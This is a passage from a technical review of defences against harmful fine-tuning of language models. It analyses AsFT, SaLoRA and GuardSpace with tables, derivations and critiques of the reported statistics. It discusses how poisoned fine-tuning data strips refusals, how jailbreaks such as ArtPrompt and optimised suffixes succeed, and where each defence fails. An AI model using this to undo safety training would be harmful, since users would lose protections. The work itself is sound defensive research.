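| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
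| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and short in the other. The ratios are rough. For Llama-2, they tested 100 steps between −0.5 and 0.5, so the harmful distance of 0.0099 is about one step.

The gap is still large, and it shows that refusals fail quickly along the direction produced by harmful fine-tuning. But it doesn't show that $V$ is unusually safe, because the harmful direction comes from training on compliance with harmful requests, and almost any other direction might look safe beside it. Showing that $V$ is unusually safe would require tolerated distances for random directions and for harmless fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues give neither.

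### How close to orthogonal is chance?

The evidence linking harmful fine-tuning to the complement of $V$ comes from cosine similarities. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful samples and compared each weight change with $V$. They report an average cosine of 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and conclude that harmful updates are much closer to orthogonal to $V$ than chance would produce.

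The random figure is too large, though. Peng and colleagues give the expected size of the cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For a single 4096 by 4096 matrix, $n$ is 16,777,216.

| Comparison with $V$ | Size of cosine |
|---|---|
| Chance, all 6.7 billion parameters | 0.00001 |
| Chance, one 4096 by 4096 matrix | 0.00019 |
| Harmful updates, as reported | 0.00063 |
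| Random directions, as reported | 0.0085 |

The reported random cosine of 0.0085 is not a chance level for whole matrices. It is the average size expected in about 8,800 dimensions, and even one matrix has far more entries than that. The reported spread is also oddly small, at about 0.3% of the mean, whereas the size of a single random cosine typically varies by about three quarters of its mean. Averaging over very many short vectors, such as single rows of the matrices, could produce both numbers.

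Compared with the correct chance level, harmful updates are slightly more aligned with $V$ than random ones, by a factor of about three for a single matrix. They are still nearly orthogonal to $V$, as are almost all directions in a space this large. The cosines are therefore not evidence that harm is specially related to the complement of $V$.

### Harmless updates lie in the complement too

Even if harmful updates did lie almost wholly in the complement, that wouldn't show that the complement is harmful, because harmless updates might lie there too. Yang and colleagues say they also derived weight changes from benign data, but they report no cosine for them in either the preprint or the published AAAI version. That cosine is likely also close to zero.

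Random directions provide a more direct test of whether movement in the complement is generally dangerous, as the paper's image of a "safety cliff" implies. A random change to the weights is almost entirely orthogonal to $V$, yet Peng and colleagues found that small random changes don't break refusals.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, over 90% of random directions cause no measured loss of safety on AdvBench when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. On a 4096 by 4096 matrix, noise of that size has a Frobenius norm of about 41. Random low-rank updates would be a harder test, because random noise spreads its effect over thousands of directions in each matrix, whereas a rank-8 adapter concentrates it in eight.

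Chen and colleagues also scaled real fine-tuning directions to the same length as the noise and compared them. The change from Qwen2.5-7B to an official further-trained version was about as safe as random noise. Training on Alpaca produced a direction with a narrower safe range. Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data produced a direction along which safety collapsed rapidly, while mathematics, coding and general ability held up. Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning follows something close to the worst possible direction.

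The complement of $V$ therefore contains some very harmful directions among many harmless ones. Penalising all of it should reduce harm by slowing movement in the harmful directions, but it also slows movement in the harmless ones. The evidence for the narrow basin does not show that $V$ is the right subspace to exempt.

### Moving backwards along V

Exempting $V$ from the penalty also lets fine-tuning move the weights back along $V$ to the base model. Peng and colleagues measured the attack success rate along the line between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. As expected, the rate was much higher at the base end, while close to the chat model it stayed low and flat.

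The tolerated distances can hide this asymmetry, because Yang and colleagues define the measure as the largest distance forwards or backwards. A model that tolerated 0.1287 forwards and much less backwards would get the same score as one that tolerated 0.1287 in both directions. If the norm of $V$ were 3% of the norm of the weights, for instance, the base model would lie roughly 0.03 backwards, well within the reported range. The refusal-phrase check also makes the distances harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues noticed that the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt when given the chat template, and the check counted this as a refusal.

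Harmful fine-tuning does not seem to move the weights backwards along $V$. The cosine near zero, measured without the penalty, means that they moved little along $V$ in either direction. Penalising every other direction makes it relatively easier to move back toward the base model. But the harmful scores Yang and colleagues report keep falling as $\lambda$ rises, so there is no sign that this happened in their experiments.

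### Is the penalty more than shrinkage?

The form of $C$ determines whether, and how much, the penalty depends on $V$. Yang and colleagues give only the exact projector. As the previous section explained, this projector makes the penalty zero when $V$ is square and full-rank, and it is undefined when $V$ has fewer rows than columns.

Both problems arise with the default settings, which adapt the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Both matrices are square in Llama-2-7B, and the value matrices have fewer rows than columns in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A pseudoinverse would repair the formula, but the result would again be the identity if $V$ had full row rank. Since the penalty changed the results, either the computation differed from the printed formula, $V$ was far from full rank, or rounding errors in the inverse caused the change.

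One possibility, mentioned earlier, is that $C$ treats $V$ as a single long vector, which would match the way the paper computes its cosines. Then, by Pythagoras,

$$\|(I - C)\Delta W\|_F^2 = (1 - \cos^2\theta)\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta W$ and $V$. With the reported cosine of 0.00063, the factor in brackets is 0.9999996. The loss would be almost exactly $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, an ordinary penalty on the size of the update, and replacing $V$ with a random vector would make no practical difference.

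The penalty could instead use Safe LoRA's substitute as $C$. If $\|V\|_F$ is about 2, as in the earlier illustration, the substitute gives most output directions a weight near zero, so $I - C$ leaves them nearly unchanged. Even a direction holding 10% of the squared norm of $V$ would get a weight of only 0.2, so the penalty on movement along it would still be $0.8^2$, or 64%, of its full value. This penalty, too, is close to ordinary shrinkage.

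| Form of $C$ | What the penalty does |
|---|---|
| Exact projector, square full-rank $V$ | nothing |
| Exact projector, $V$ with fewer rows than columns | undefined |
| $V$ as one long vector | shrinks the whole update almost equally |
| Safe LoRA's substitute, with $\lVert V\rVert_F$ about 2 | shrinks nearly the whole update, the main directions of $V$ somewhat less |
| Projector onto the main directions of $V$ | shrinks only the part outside those directions |

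Only the last of these is clearly the inside constraint that the paper describes, and it needs a cutoff that the printed loss lacks. It is unclear from the formulas alone which version produced the results.

One could test whether the direction matters by training with $\lambda\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, choosing $\lambda$ so that the final update is the same size as under AsFT, and comparing the harmful scores. Yang and colleagues did not include this control. Their closest baseline is Lisa, a defence that limits how far the weights drift, but it also trains on safety data, so it does not isolate the effect of size. The answer matters considerably in practice because a plain size penalty needs neither $V$ nor a base model.

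### Results against plain fine-tuning

The penalty sharply reduced harmful answers. In the default experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 examples for ten epochs with $\lambda = 1$. The main task was AG News, in which the model sorts news articles into four categories. The harmful score comes from a moderation model released with the BeaverTails safety dataset. All figures in the table are percentages except the AlpacaEval utility score, which is out of 100 and based on GPT-4o mini's grading of the answers.

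| Model and task | Poison ratio $p$ | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, AsFT | Utility, plain | Utility, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 0.1 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 0.2 | 46.8 | 6.0 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 0.5 | 68.4 | 15.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 0.1 | 48.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
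| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AlpacaEval | 0.1 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 49.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AG News | 0.1 | 73.6 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, AG News | 0.1 | 49.2 | 5.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It, AG News | 0.1 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 86.6 |

The benefit is clearest with poisoned data. Harmless data does less damage to safety, and on AG News the harmful score fell only from 2.4% to 1.6%. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 test requests, so this drop is probably from six unsafe answers to four. The score fell further after harmless training on GSM8K mathematics problems (8.8% to 2.4%) and on AlpacaEval (5.4% to 2.8%).

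AsFT is less effective against heavy poisoning, as one would expect from a soft penalty. When 30% to 60% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, its harmful score averaged 19.7%, compared with 63.5% for plain fine-tuning.

The method may have a large utility gain on AlpacaEval, even though it restricts learning, because a smaller update preserves more of the chat model's original quality. Training on Alpaca-style data can make a chat model's answers worse, as the earlier fall in Llama-2's MT-Bench score showed. The gain was also measured on only 70 prompts.

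Results from a second moderation model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, supported the main finding. Averaged over poison ratios from 0 to 0.2 on AG News, its harmful scores were 18.5% for plain fine-tuning and 1.2% for AsFT, compared with 21.5% and 4.1% from the first judge. The two judges' scores differed much more for SafeInstr, a defence that adds safety examples to the training data, at 15.6% and 39.6% in the same condition.

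AsFT also helped somewhat against jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. Averaged over the same poison ratios, the attack success rate fell from 21.4% to 12.0% for ArtPrompt, which hides words in drawings made of text characters. It fell from 11.1% to 7.0% for LLM-DRA, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it.

The penalty also works without an adapter. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B on AG News, adding the penalty reduced the average harmful score from 22.0% to 5.0%, and accuracy stayed at about 88%. Training took 7.5% longer and used 8.3% more memory.

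### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Yang and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 and say it needs little tuning. Their results at $p = 0.1$ on Llama-2-7B-Chat mostly support this. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy.

| $\lambda$ | AG News | SST-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 26.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 / 84.4 | 18.8 / 94.0 | 42.8 / 25.4 |
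| 0.1 | 7.2 / 83.9 | 9.2 / 93.8 | 13.5 / 24.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 6.0 / 93.3 | 3.2 / 23.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 / 81.9 | 2.4 / 91.4 | 1.2 / 18.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 / 74.5 | 1.2 / 89.5 | 0.4 / 15.6 |

On the two classification tasks, accuracy falls by at most about three points across the recommended range of $\lambda$. On GSM8K, the model loses more than a quarter of its accuracy at $\lambda = 10$, the upper end of the range. Mathematics probably requires a larger change to the weights than sorting news does, and the penalty limits that change.

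The GSM8K column also conflicts with the paper's main comparison, in which plain fine-tuning scores 23.8% accuracy and AsFT with $\lambda = 1$ scores 26.0%. The table above swaps these two accuracies and gives a harmful score of 3.2% at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 14.4% in the main comparison. At least one of the two sets must contain an error. The discrepancy also affects other work, because Zhang and colleagues use 14.4% and 26.0% as their baseline. Averaged over five poison ratios, GSM8K accuracy was 24.5% for plain fine-tuning and 24.3% for AsFT, so the safest reading is that the penalty has little effect on mathematics at the default strength.

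The pattern of these results does not show whether $V$ matters, because a plain size penalty would also reduce harm first and accuracy later as it pulled the adapter back toward the aligned model. A size penalty would also limit the damage from a high learning rate, so it could explain why Yang and colleagues found that AsFT keeps harmful scores low over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that rely on added safety data. The difference should appear at very large $\lambda$, where a size penalty would reduce accuracy to that of the model before fine-tuning. A constraint that only keeps the adapter inside the subspace would still let it learn there, so accuracy should level off higher.

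### Reversing the penalty

The strongest evidence for penalising movement away from $V$ is the reversed experiment described earlier, in which penalising movement along $V$ left the harmful score high. Yang and colleagues interpret this as confirming that harm comes from the complement of $V$.

But the two penalties may differ greatly in strength. If $V$ is one long vector, the reversed penalty applies only to a fraction $\cos^2\theta \approx 0.0000004$ of the update's squared norm. Even with $\lambda = 100$, it would penalise the update about as much as plain shrinkage with $\lambda = 0.00004$. The weakest positive setting in the forward experiment was 0.01, which reduced the harmful score on AG News only from 17.6% to 14.4%. The reversed penalty would therefore fail whether or not $V$ was related to safety.

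The comparison would be much more informative if the subspace contained half of the output directions, because both penalties would then restrict a similar share of a typical update. Reporting the size of the final update in each run would also help.

### A variant that needs no base model

For models without a published base checkpoint, Yang and colleagues propose fine-tuning on harmful data to find harmful directions, then steering later training toward the orthogonal complement of those directions. This constrains updates to stay outside a harmful subspace, whereas the main method penalises them for moving away from the alignment direction.

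The variant works less well than the main method. With poison ratios from 0 to 0.2 on AG News, its harmful score averaged 12.4%, compared with 4.1% for the main method and 21.5% for plain fine-tuning. At $p = 0.2$, the variant's score was 26.0%. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

Yang and colleagues preferred to penalise everything outside $V$ because, they note, the harmful direction varies with the data and the model. If harmful fine-tuning always moved the weights in the same few directions, penalising only those should have worked best. The broader penalty covers harmful directions that nobody has identified in advance, but so would a penalty on the size of the whole update. The variant that penalises specific harmful directions also needs a set of harmful training examples, which the main method does not.

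## A frozen projector built into the adapter

AsFT penalises weight updates in forbidden directions, whereas SaLoRA prevents them with a fixed matrix inside the adapter. Li and colleagues compute that matrix from the model's activations on harmful prompts rather than from the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, so the method also works when the developer has not published the base model. GuardSpace (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) puts a similar matrix on the input side of the adapter.

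### What SaLoRA sets out to preserve

Li and colleagues began by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, for each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with safe answers from harmless text. When they applied the same probes to models fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning changes the "safety features", meaning the activations on harmful prompts and their safe answers, so much that the refusal mechanism no longer responds to them.

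The drop shows that the activations moved, but not that the model stopped distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a fixed probe also fails when fine-tuning shifts all its scores past the threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) found such shifts after harmful fine-tuning. The probes still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, even where the old threshold had stopped working.

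Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that harmless data will disturb safety-related weights. They assume that a part $W_S$ of the weight matrix responds to harmful prompts, and that harmless inputs $X$ activate it too. If $D$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient for the adapter update is $DX^\top$, and

$$\|W_S (DX^\top)^\top\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(D)\,\|W_S X\|_F$$

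So the gradient overlaps with $W_S$ whenever the right-hand side of the bound is positive. The bound holds only if the batch has no more tokens than the layer has outputs. In Llama-2-7B the limit is 4,096 tokens, or 16 examples of 256 tokens each. The bound also describes overlap on the input side of the matrix, while SaLoRA's projector acts on the output side, so the argument is a better motivation for GuardSpace than for SaLoRA.

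### Building the projector

The construction happens once, before training, and separately for each weight matrix $W$ that gets an adapter:

1. Run the aligned model on about 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, each followed by a safe answer, and record the inputs to the layer as the columns of $X_h$.
2. Compute the layer's outputs on them, $WX_h$.
3. Take the top 32 left singular vectors of $WX_h$ as the columns of $U$. Li and colleagues call this number the safety rank.
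4. Freeze $C = I - UU^\top$ and place it in front of the adapter, so that the adapter's output is $CBAx$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$.

The columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so $U^\top U = I$ and

$$U^\top CBA = (U^\top - U^\top UU^\top)BA = (U^\top - U^\top)BA = 0$$

This holds for every $B$ and $A$, and therefore at every training step, whatever the data and the learning rate.

As an example, suppose a layer has three outputs, and two harmful prompts produce the features $(3, 4, 1)$ and $(3, 4, -1)$. The top left singular vector is $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with a singular value of about 7.07. The next is $(0, 0, 1)$, with a singular value of about 1.41. A safety rank of 1 protects only $u$:

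$$C = I - uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 & 0 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $B$ is the column $(5, 0, 1)$, then $CB = (3.2, -2.4, 1)$, and its dot product with $u$ is $1.92 - 1.92 = 0$. If training moves $B$ to $(5, 10, 1)$, then $CB = (-1.6, 1.2, 1)$, and its dot product with $u$ is still zero.

With the first of these values of $B$, and an input for which $Ax = 1$, the output on the first harmful prompt changes from $(3, 4, 1)$ to $(6.2, 1.6, 2)$. Its component along $u$ stays at 5, but the change is 81% as long as the original output. An update can therefore preserve the main safety directions and still greatly alter the layer's response to a harmful prompt.

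Li and colleagues want to minimise the overlap between the adapter's contribution on harmful prompts and the original features $WX_h$. They can't calculate this overlap before training because it depends on the final $B$ and $A$, so they minimise an upper bound, which is the size of the adapter's contribution times the size of $CWX_h$. Setting $C = 0$ would make the bound zero but disable the adapter, so they fix the number of directions to remove. The size of $CWX_h$ is then the largest remaining singular value, the 33rd. In the example, this size drops from 7.07 to 1.41.

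The calculation uses no harmless prompts. It finds the directions in which the layer's outputs are largest on harmful text, but in some of these directions the outputs may be just as large on any text. In the example, the protected direction is what the two harmful prompts have in common, and a cooking question might share it too.

### Why the matrix sits inside the adapter

Removing the protected directions from the gradient instead would give a weaker guarantee, because common optimizers rescale each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient is $(5, 0)$. Projection turns the gradient into $(3.2, -2.4)$, which is orthogonal to $u$. On its first step, the Adam optimizer divides each entry by its own size, so the step is proportional to $(1, -1)$. The dot product of $(1, -1)$ with $u$ is $-0.2$, so the update again has a component along the protected direction.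 In SaLoRA the same rescaling can push $B$ along $u$, but $C$ removes that component before it reaches the layer's output.

### A starting point fitted to the task

An ordinary LoRA adapter starts at zero. Li and colleagues found that their projector made training harder, so they start $B$ and $A$ from parts of $W$ that matter for the new task. They run the model on task examples, record the layer's outputs, and take the top 32 left singular vectors as the columns of $U_t$. They also take the $r$ largest terms of the singular value decomposition of $W$ itself, which together form a rank-$r$ matrix $W_r = U_rS_rQ_r^\top$. The starting values are

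$$B_0 = U_tU_t^\top U_r\sqrt{S_r}, \qquad A_0 = \sqrt{S_r}\,Q_r^\top$$

so that $B_0A_0 = U_tU_t^\top W_r$, the part of $W_r$ that lies in the task's main output directions. Dividing the singular values between the two factors keeps their norms, and hence their gradients, roughly balanced.

This adapter is not zero, so adding it would change the model before training began. To prevent that, Li and colleagues subtract its starting value from the frozen weights, $W' = W - CB_0A_0$. The layer then computes

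$$W'x + CBAx = Wx + C(BA - B_0A_0)x$$

At the first step $BA = B_0A_0$, so the layer returns exactly $Wx$. Later the update is $\Delta W = C(BA - B_0A_0)$, which still satisfies $U^\top \Delta W = 0$. This update can have rank up to $2r$ because it is the difference between two rank-$r$ matrices. A SaLoRA adapter with a nominal rank of 16 can therefore make a rank-32 change with no more trainable parameters than a LoRA adapter of the same nominal rank.

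For a 4096 by 4096 layer, $C$ has as many entries as $W$, so saving it would defeat the purpose of a small adapter. After training, the user instead multiplies $C$ into $B$ and saves the product $CB$, which is the same size as $B$. Rebuilding $W'$ also requires the starting factors, so the saved adapter is twice as large as an ordinary one. The extra size matters little because most published adapters take up only tens of megabytes. The user can then merge the saved adapter into the weights before running the model.

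### What the hard constraint costs

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the starting values by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 15,000 commonsense questions. When they kept the projector but used LoRA's usual starting values, average accuracy was lower than with plain LoRA. They suggest that the projector changes the gradients in a way that hurts convergence.

The projector removes only 32 of 4,096 output directions, less than 1%, so the loss probably comes from which directions it removes. These are the directions the layer uses most on harmful text, and it may well rely on them for commonsense questions too. A hard constraint excludes a direction no matter how much the task would gain from it.

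With the task-specific initialization, SaLoRA was more accurate than LoRA at all three ranks. The comparison also includes the LoRA variants DoRA, which trains the norms of the weights as well, and PiSSA, which initializes its adapter from the main singular directions of $W$. Neither has a safety mechanism. Each cell gives the average accuracy on eight commonsense tests, then the harmful rate as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, both in per cent.

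| Rank | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2 / 7.8 | 61.3 / 2.9 | 61.2 / 5.8 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| 32 | 60.5 / 5.8 | 61.9 / 7.8 | 61.9 / 9.4 | 62.3 / 1.4 |
| 64 | 62.8 / 8.5 | 63.5 / 9.4 | 65.9 / 10.1 | 65.7 / 0.7 |

The accuracy gain over LoRA must come from the starting point, since using the projector without that starting point made accuracy worse. PiSSA supports this explanation, because it has a similar starting point and no projector, and it gains two points over LoRA at rank 16. Li and colleagues do not report results for the task-specific starting point without the projector, which would have directly measured how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

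Much of the gain also comes from one test, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. At rank 16, SaLoRA scored 49.3% on it and LoRA scored 32.6%. Averaged over the other seven tests, SaLoRA scored 64.8%, LoRA 62.9% and DoRA 65.3%. At rank 32, LoRA was slightly ahead of SaLoRA on those seven, by 64.7% to 64.4%. SaLoRA seems to lose little or no accuracy here, but it doesn't improve commonsense reasoning broadly.

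### Safety after training on Alpaca

The safety benefit is much clearer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch and tested them on the 30% of AdvBench not used to build the projectors. The table gives harmful rates in per cent at rank 16, again judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
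| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 47.8 |
| LoRA | 23.7 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 82.5 |
| DoRA | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.1 | 64.5 |
| PiSSA | 31.7 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 83.3 |
| SaLoRA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 31.7 |

At rank 32, SaLoRA's rate was between 1.4% and 4.4% for the three Llama models and 36.5% for Mistral. However, SaLoRA used about 300 examples from the same list as the test prompts, while the three ordinary adapters used no safety data. The results show that the projector generalises to similar requests, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

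The Mistral result is odd because a constraint that only preserves safety should not make a model safer than it was. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, leaving the safety features relatively stronger. Alternatively, the Alpaca data may teach the model some refusals, and SaLoRA may allow this while blocking some of the damage to safety.

A one-sentence reminder in the prompt to be responsible also lowered the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 23.7% to 11.7% with LoRA and from 3.5% to 1.4% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about as resistant as the original model to a 128-token jailbreak suffix that Li and colleagues had optimised on two other models.

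When the probe experiment was repeated on Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe accuracy at each layer after SaLoRA training was close to that of the original model. The algebra alone does not guarantee this, because it fixes only what each adapter adds to its own layer, while the probes read activations that also depend on all the earlier layers.

At rank 32 on one A100 GPU, the whole process took about 5% longer than LoRA. Training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 for LoRA, and building the projectors and starting values added about seven minutes.

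Other researchers have had less success with the method. Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 5,000 Alpaca examples and measured refusals on 100 harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% before fine-tuning, 95% after LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. Qwen3-4B refused 100% before and 99% after either method. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage, so SaLoRA had little to prevent. The Llama result does show that Alpaca training can increase refusals, as may have happened with Mistral. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA for their own comparison, but it did worse than every baseline they report and they left it out. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) found in *Beyond Average Safety* that SaLoRA was about as harmful as undefended fine-tuning on heavily poisoned data. However, they describe their version as projecting the gradient, which may not give the original guarantee.

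### GuardSpace's input-side projector

Unlike SaLoRA, GuardSpace is designed to keep a layer's entire output unchanged on harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues record the layer's inputs on 520 harmful prompts as the columns of $X$ and compute $K = XX^\top$. Any eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue zero is orthogonal to every recorded input. These eigenvectors form the columns of $N$, and the projector is $P = NN^\top$, so $PX = 0$.

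The projector goes on the right of the adapter, where it acts before $A$ does. As in SaLoRA, the frozen weights absorb the starting value, so $W' = W - B_0A_0P$. For the recorded inputs, whatever $B$ and $A$ become,

$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X = WX$$

Suppose the only recorded harmful input is $(3, 4)$ and $A$ is the row $(5, 0)$. The projected row is $AP = (3.2, -2.4)$. On the recorded input, it gives $9.6 - 9.6 = 0$ instead of the 15 that $A$ alone gives. On a harmless input $(5, 0)$, it gives 16 instead of 25, so the adapter can still learn the task. On a similar but unseen harmful input $(3, 5)$, it gives $-2.4$ instead of 15, so the projector suppresses the adapter strongly but not completely.

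The projector also limits what the adapter can learn from poisoned data. A token with input $x$ and output gradient $\delta$ contributes $\delta(APx)^\top$ to the gradient for $B$ and $B^\top\delta(Px)^\top$ to the gradient for $A$. Both are zero when $Px = 0$, so inputs that resemble the recorded harmful ones barely train the adapter. SaLoRA lacks this effect because a harmful example can still train the adapter in all the unprotected output directions.

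Requiring exact zeros may leave no directions, so in practice the method probably needs a cutoff. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses a null-space projector to preserve general ability during safety training, sets its cutoff at 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues don't state a cutoff, but some directions must have survived, because the fine-tuned model would have been identical to the original if $P$ had been zero in every layer.

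### Training the parts that matter least to safety

The second part of GuardSpace is a starting point that avoids weights important for refusals. Zhang and colleagues decompose the product $WK$ instead of $W$, which gives more importance to whatever the layer does with harmful prompts. Multiplying the result by $K^{-1}$ recovers the original weights:

$$WK = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i^\top K^{-1})$$

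Zhang and colleagues freeze the components with large $\sigma_i$ and start the adapter from the 128 components with the smallest $\sigma_i$. The projector needs $K$ to have zero eigenvalues, but computing the starting point requires inverting $K$, which is impossible if it has a zero eigenvalue. So for the starting point, they add a positive amount to the diagonal of $K$ until the inverse is accurate enough. They take the prompts for the two parts from different datasets. They name RealToxicityPrompts as the source of the projector's prompts, but their citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, another set of test prompts.

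They checked the ranking by deleting up to 1,024 of the smallest components from each matrix, without training. The attack success rate on AdvBench stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. But when they initialized adapters from 1,024 components and trained them, the harmful score rose sharply, while adapters with 128 to 512 components stayed safe. They suggest that 1,024 components begin to include structure relevant to safety, which fits poorly with the deletion test. A more likely reason is that training may make the model harmful by changing weights it doesn't need in order to refuse.

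### GuardSpace's results

Zhang and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' set-up, including the BeaverTails judge, with a poison ratio of 0.1. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy, in per cent.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 2.4 / 28.9 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 1.2 / 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 2.4 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
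| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It, GSM8K | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

Harmful scores stayed close to those of the original models and barely changed with the poison ratio, and there was no consistent loss of accuracy. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, the score was between 1.2% and 3.6% at every poison ratio from 0 to 0.2, while LoRA's rose from 8.8% on clean data to 60.0% at 0.2. The Gemma row is a poor test of usefulness because Gemma was both safer and better at mathematics before fine-tuning.

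The accuracy comparison gives GuardSpace an advantage, because its adapters start from 128 components and so have 16 times as many trainable parameters per matrix as the rank-8 LoRA baseline. GuardSpace's lead over AsFT on GSM8K is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues report two conflicting harmful scores for AsFT, one above GuardSpace's 3.6% and one below it.

The ablation, run on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GSM8K, separates the two parts of the method clearly.

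| Starting point | Projector | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero, as in LoRA | no | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| zero | yes | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| components that matter little to safety | no | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| components that matter little to safety | yes | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projector provides nearly all the safety. Initializing the adapter from supposedly unimportant components gives almost no protection alone, presumably because training can move the weights far from where they began. This initialization mainly helps accuracy. With zero initialization, the projector did not reduce accuracy below LoRA's, whereas SaLoRA's projector did. Constraining the input side may interfere less with the task, or the larger adapter may have made up for the loss.

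### One layer at a time

SaLoRA's guarantee covers only what each adapter adds to its own layer, so adapters in earlier layers can still change the protected features. If they change a layer's input on a harmful prompt from $x$ to $x'$, the protected features change by $U^\top W(x' - x)$, even though the layer's own adapter contributes nothing along $U$.

Suppose the first of two layers outputs $(5, 0)$ on a harmful prompt and the constraint protects its first coordinate. An adapter can still change the output to $(5, -5)$. If the second layer's protected feature is the sum of its two inputs, that feature falls from 5 to 0, even though both layers satisfy their constraints. The probe results suggest that such drift was small after training on Alpaca, but the method does not bound it. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the band of layers that seemed responsible for refusals, harmful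 fine-tuning still removed the refusals by changing the layers above.

SaLoRA protects only 32 directions, which could also matter. Kim and colleagues argue that safety information is spread over many directions of the ordinary weights, so protecting some leaves others exposed. Their results are more encouraging for directions taken from activations. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, the average attack success rate, judged by refusal phrases, was 20.8%. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients in their activation-based coordinates lowered it to 6.8%, and freezing 10% did no better. However, those coordinates describe a layer's inputs, so they are closer to GuardSpace's directions than to SaLoRA's.

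GuardSpace's guarantee carries over from layer to layer for the recorded prompts. If every adapter leaves its layer's output unchanged, the next layer receives the same input as before, and its adapter has no effect either. With exact projectors, the whole model would therefore process a recorded prompt as it did originally and choose the first token of its answer with the same probabilities. The guarantee doesn't cover later tokens, because Zhang and colleagues record the prompts but not the answers. Protecting the first token may still be very valuable, since refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins.

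For any other prompt, the protection depends on how closely its activations match the recorded ones. A small change in an early layer moves the next layer's input further from the recorded activations, and the errors can grow through later layers. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 prompts, the harmful score on GSM8K was 24.8%. It fell to 4–6% with more than 220 prompts and then levelled off, so a few hundred were enough to cover the kinds of request in their test. They did not test any kind of harm missing from the recorded prompts.

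## Treating safety as an earlier task in continual learning

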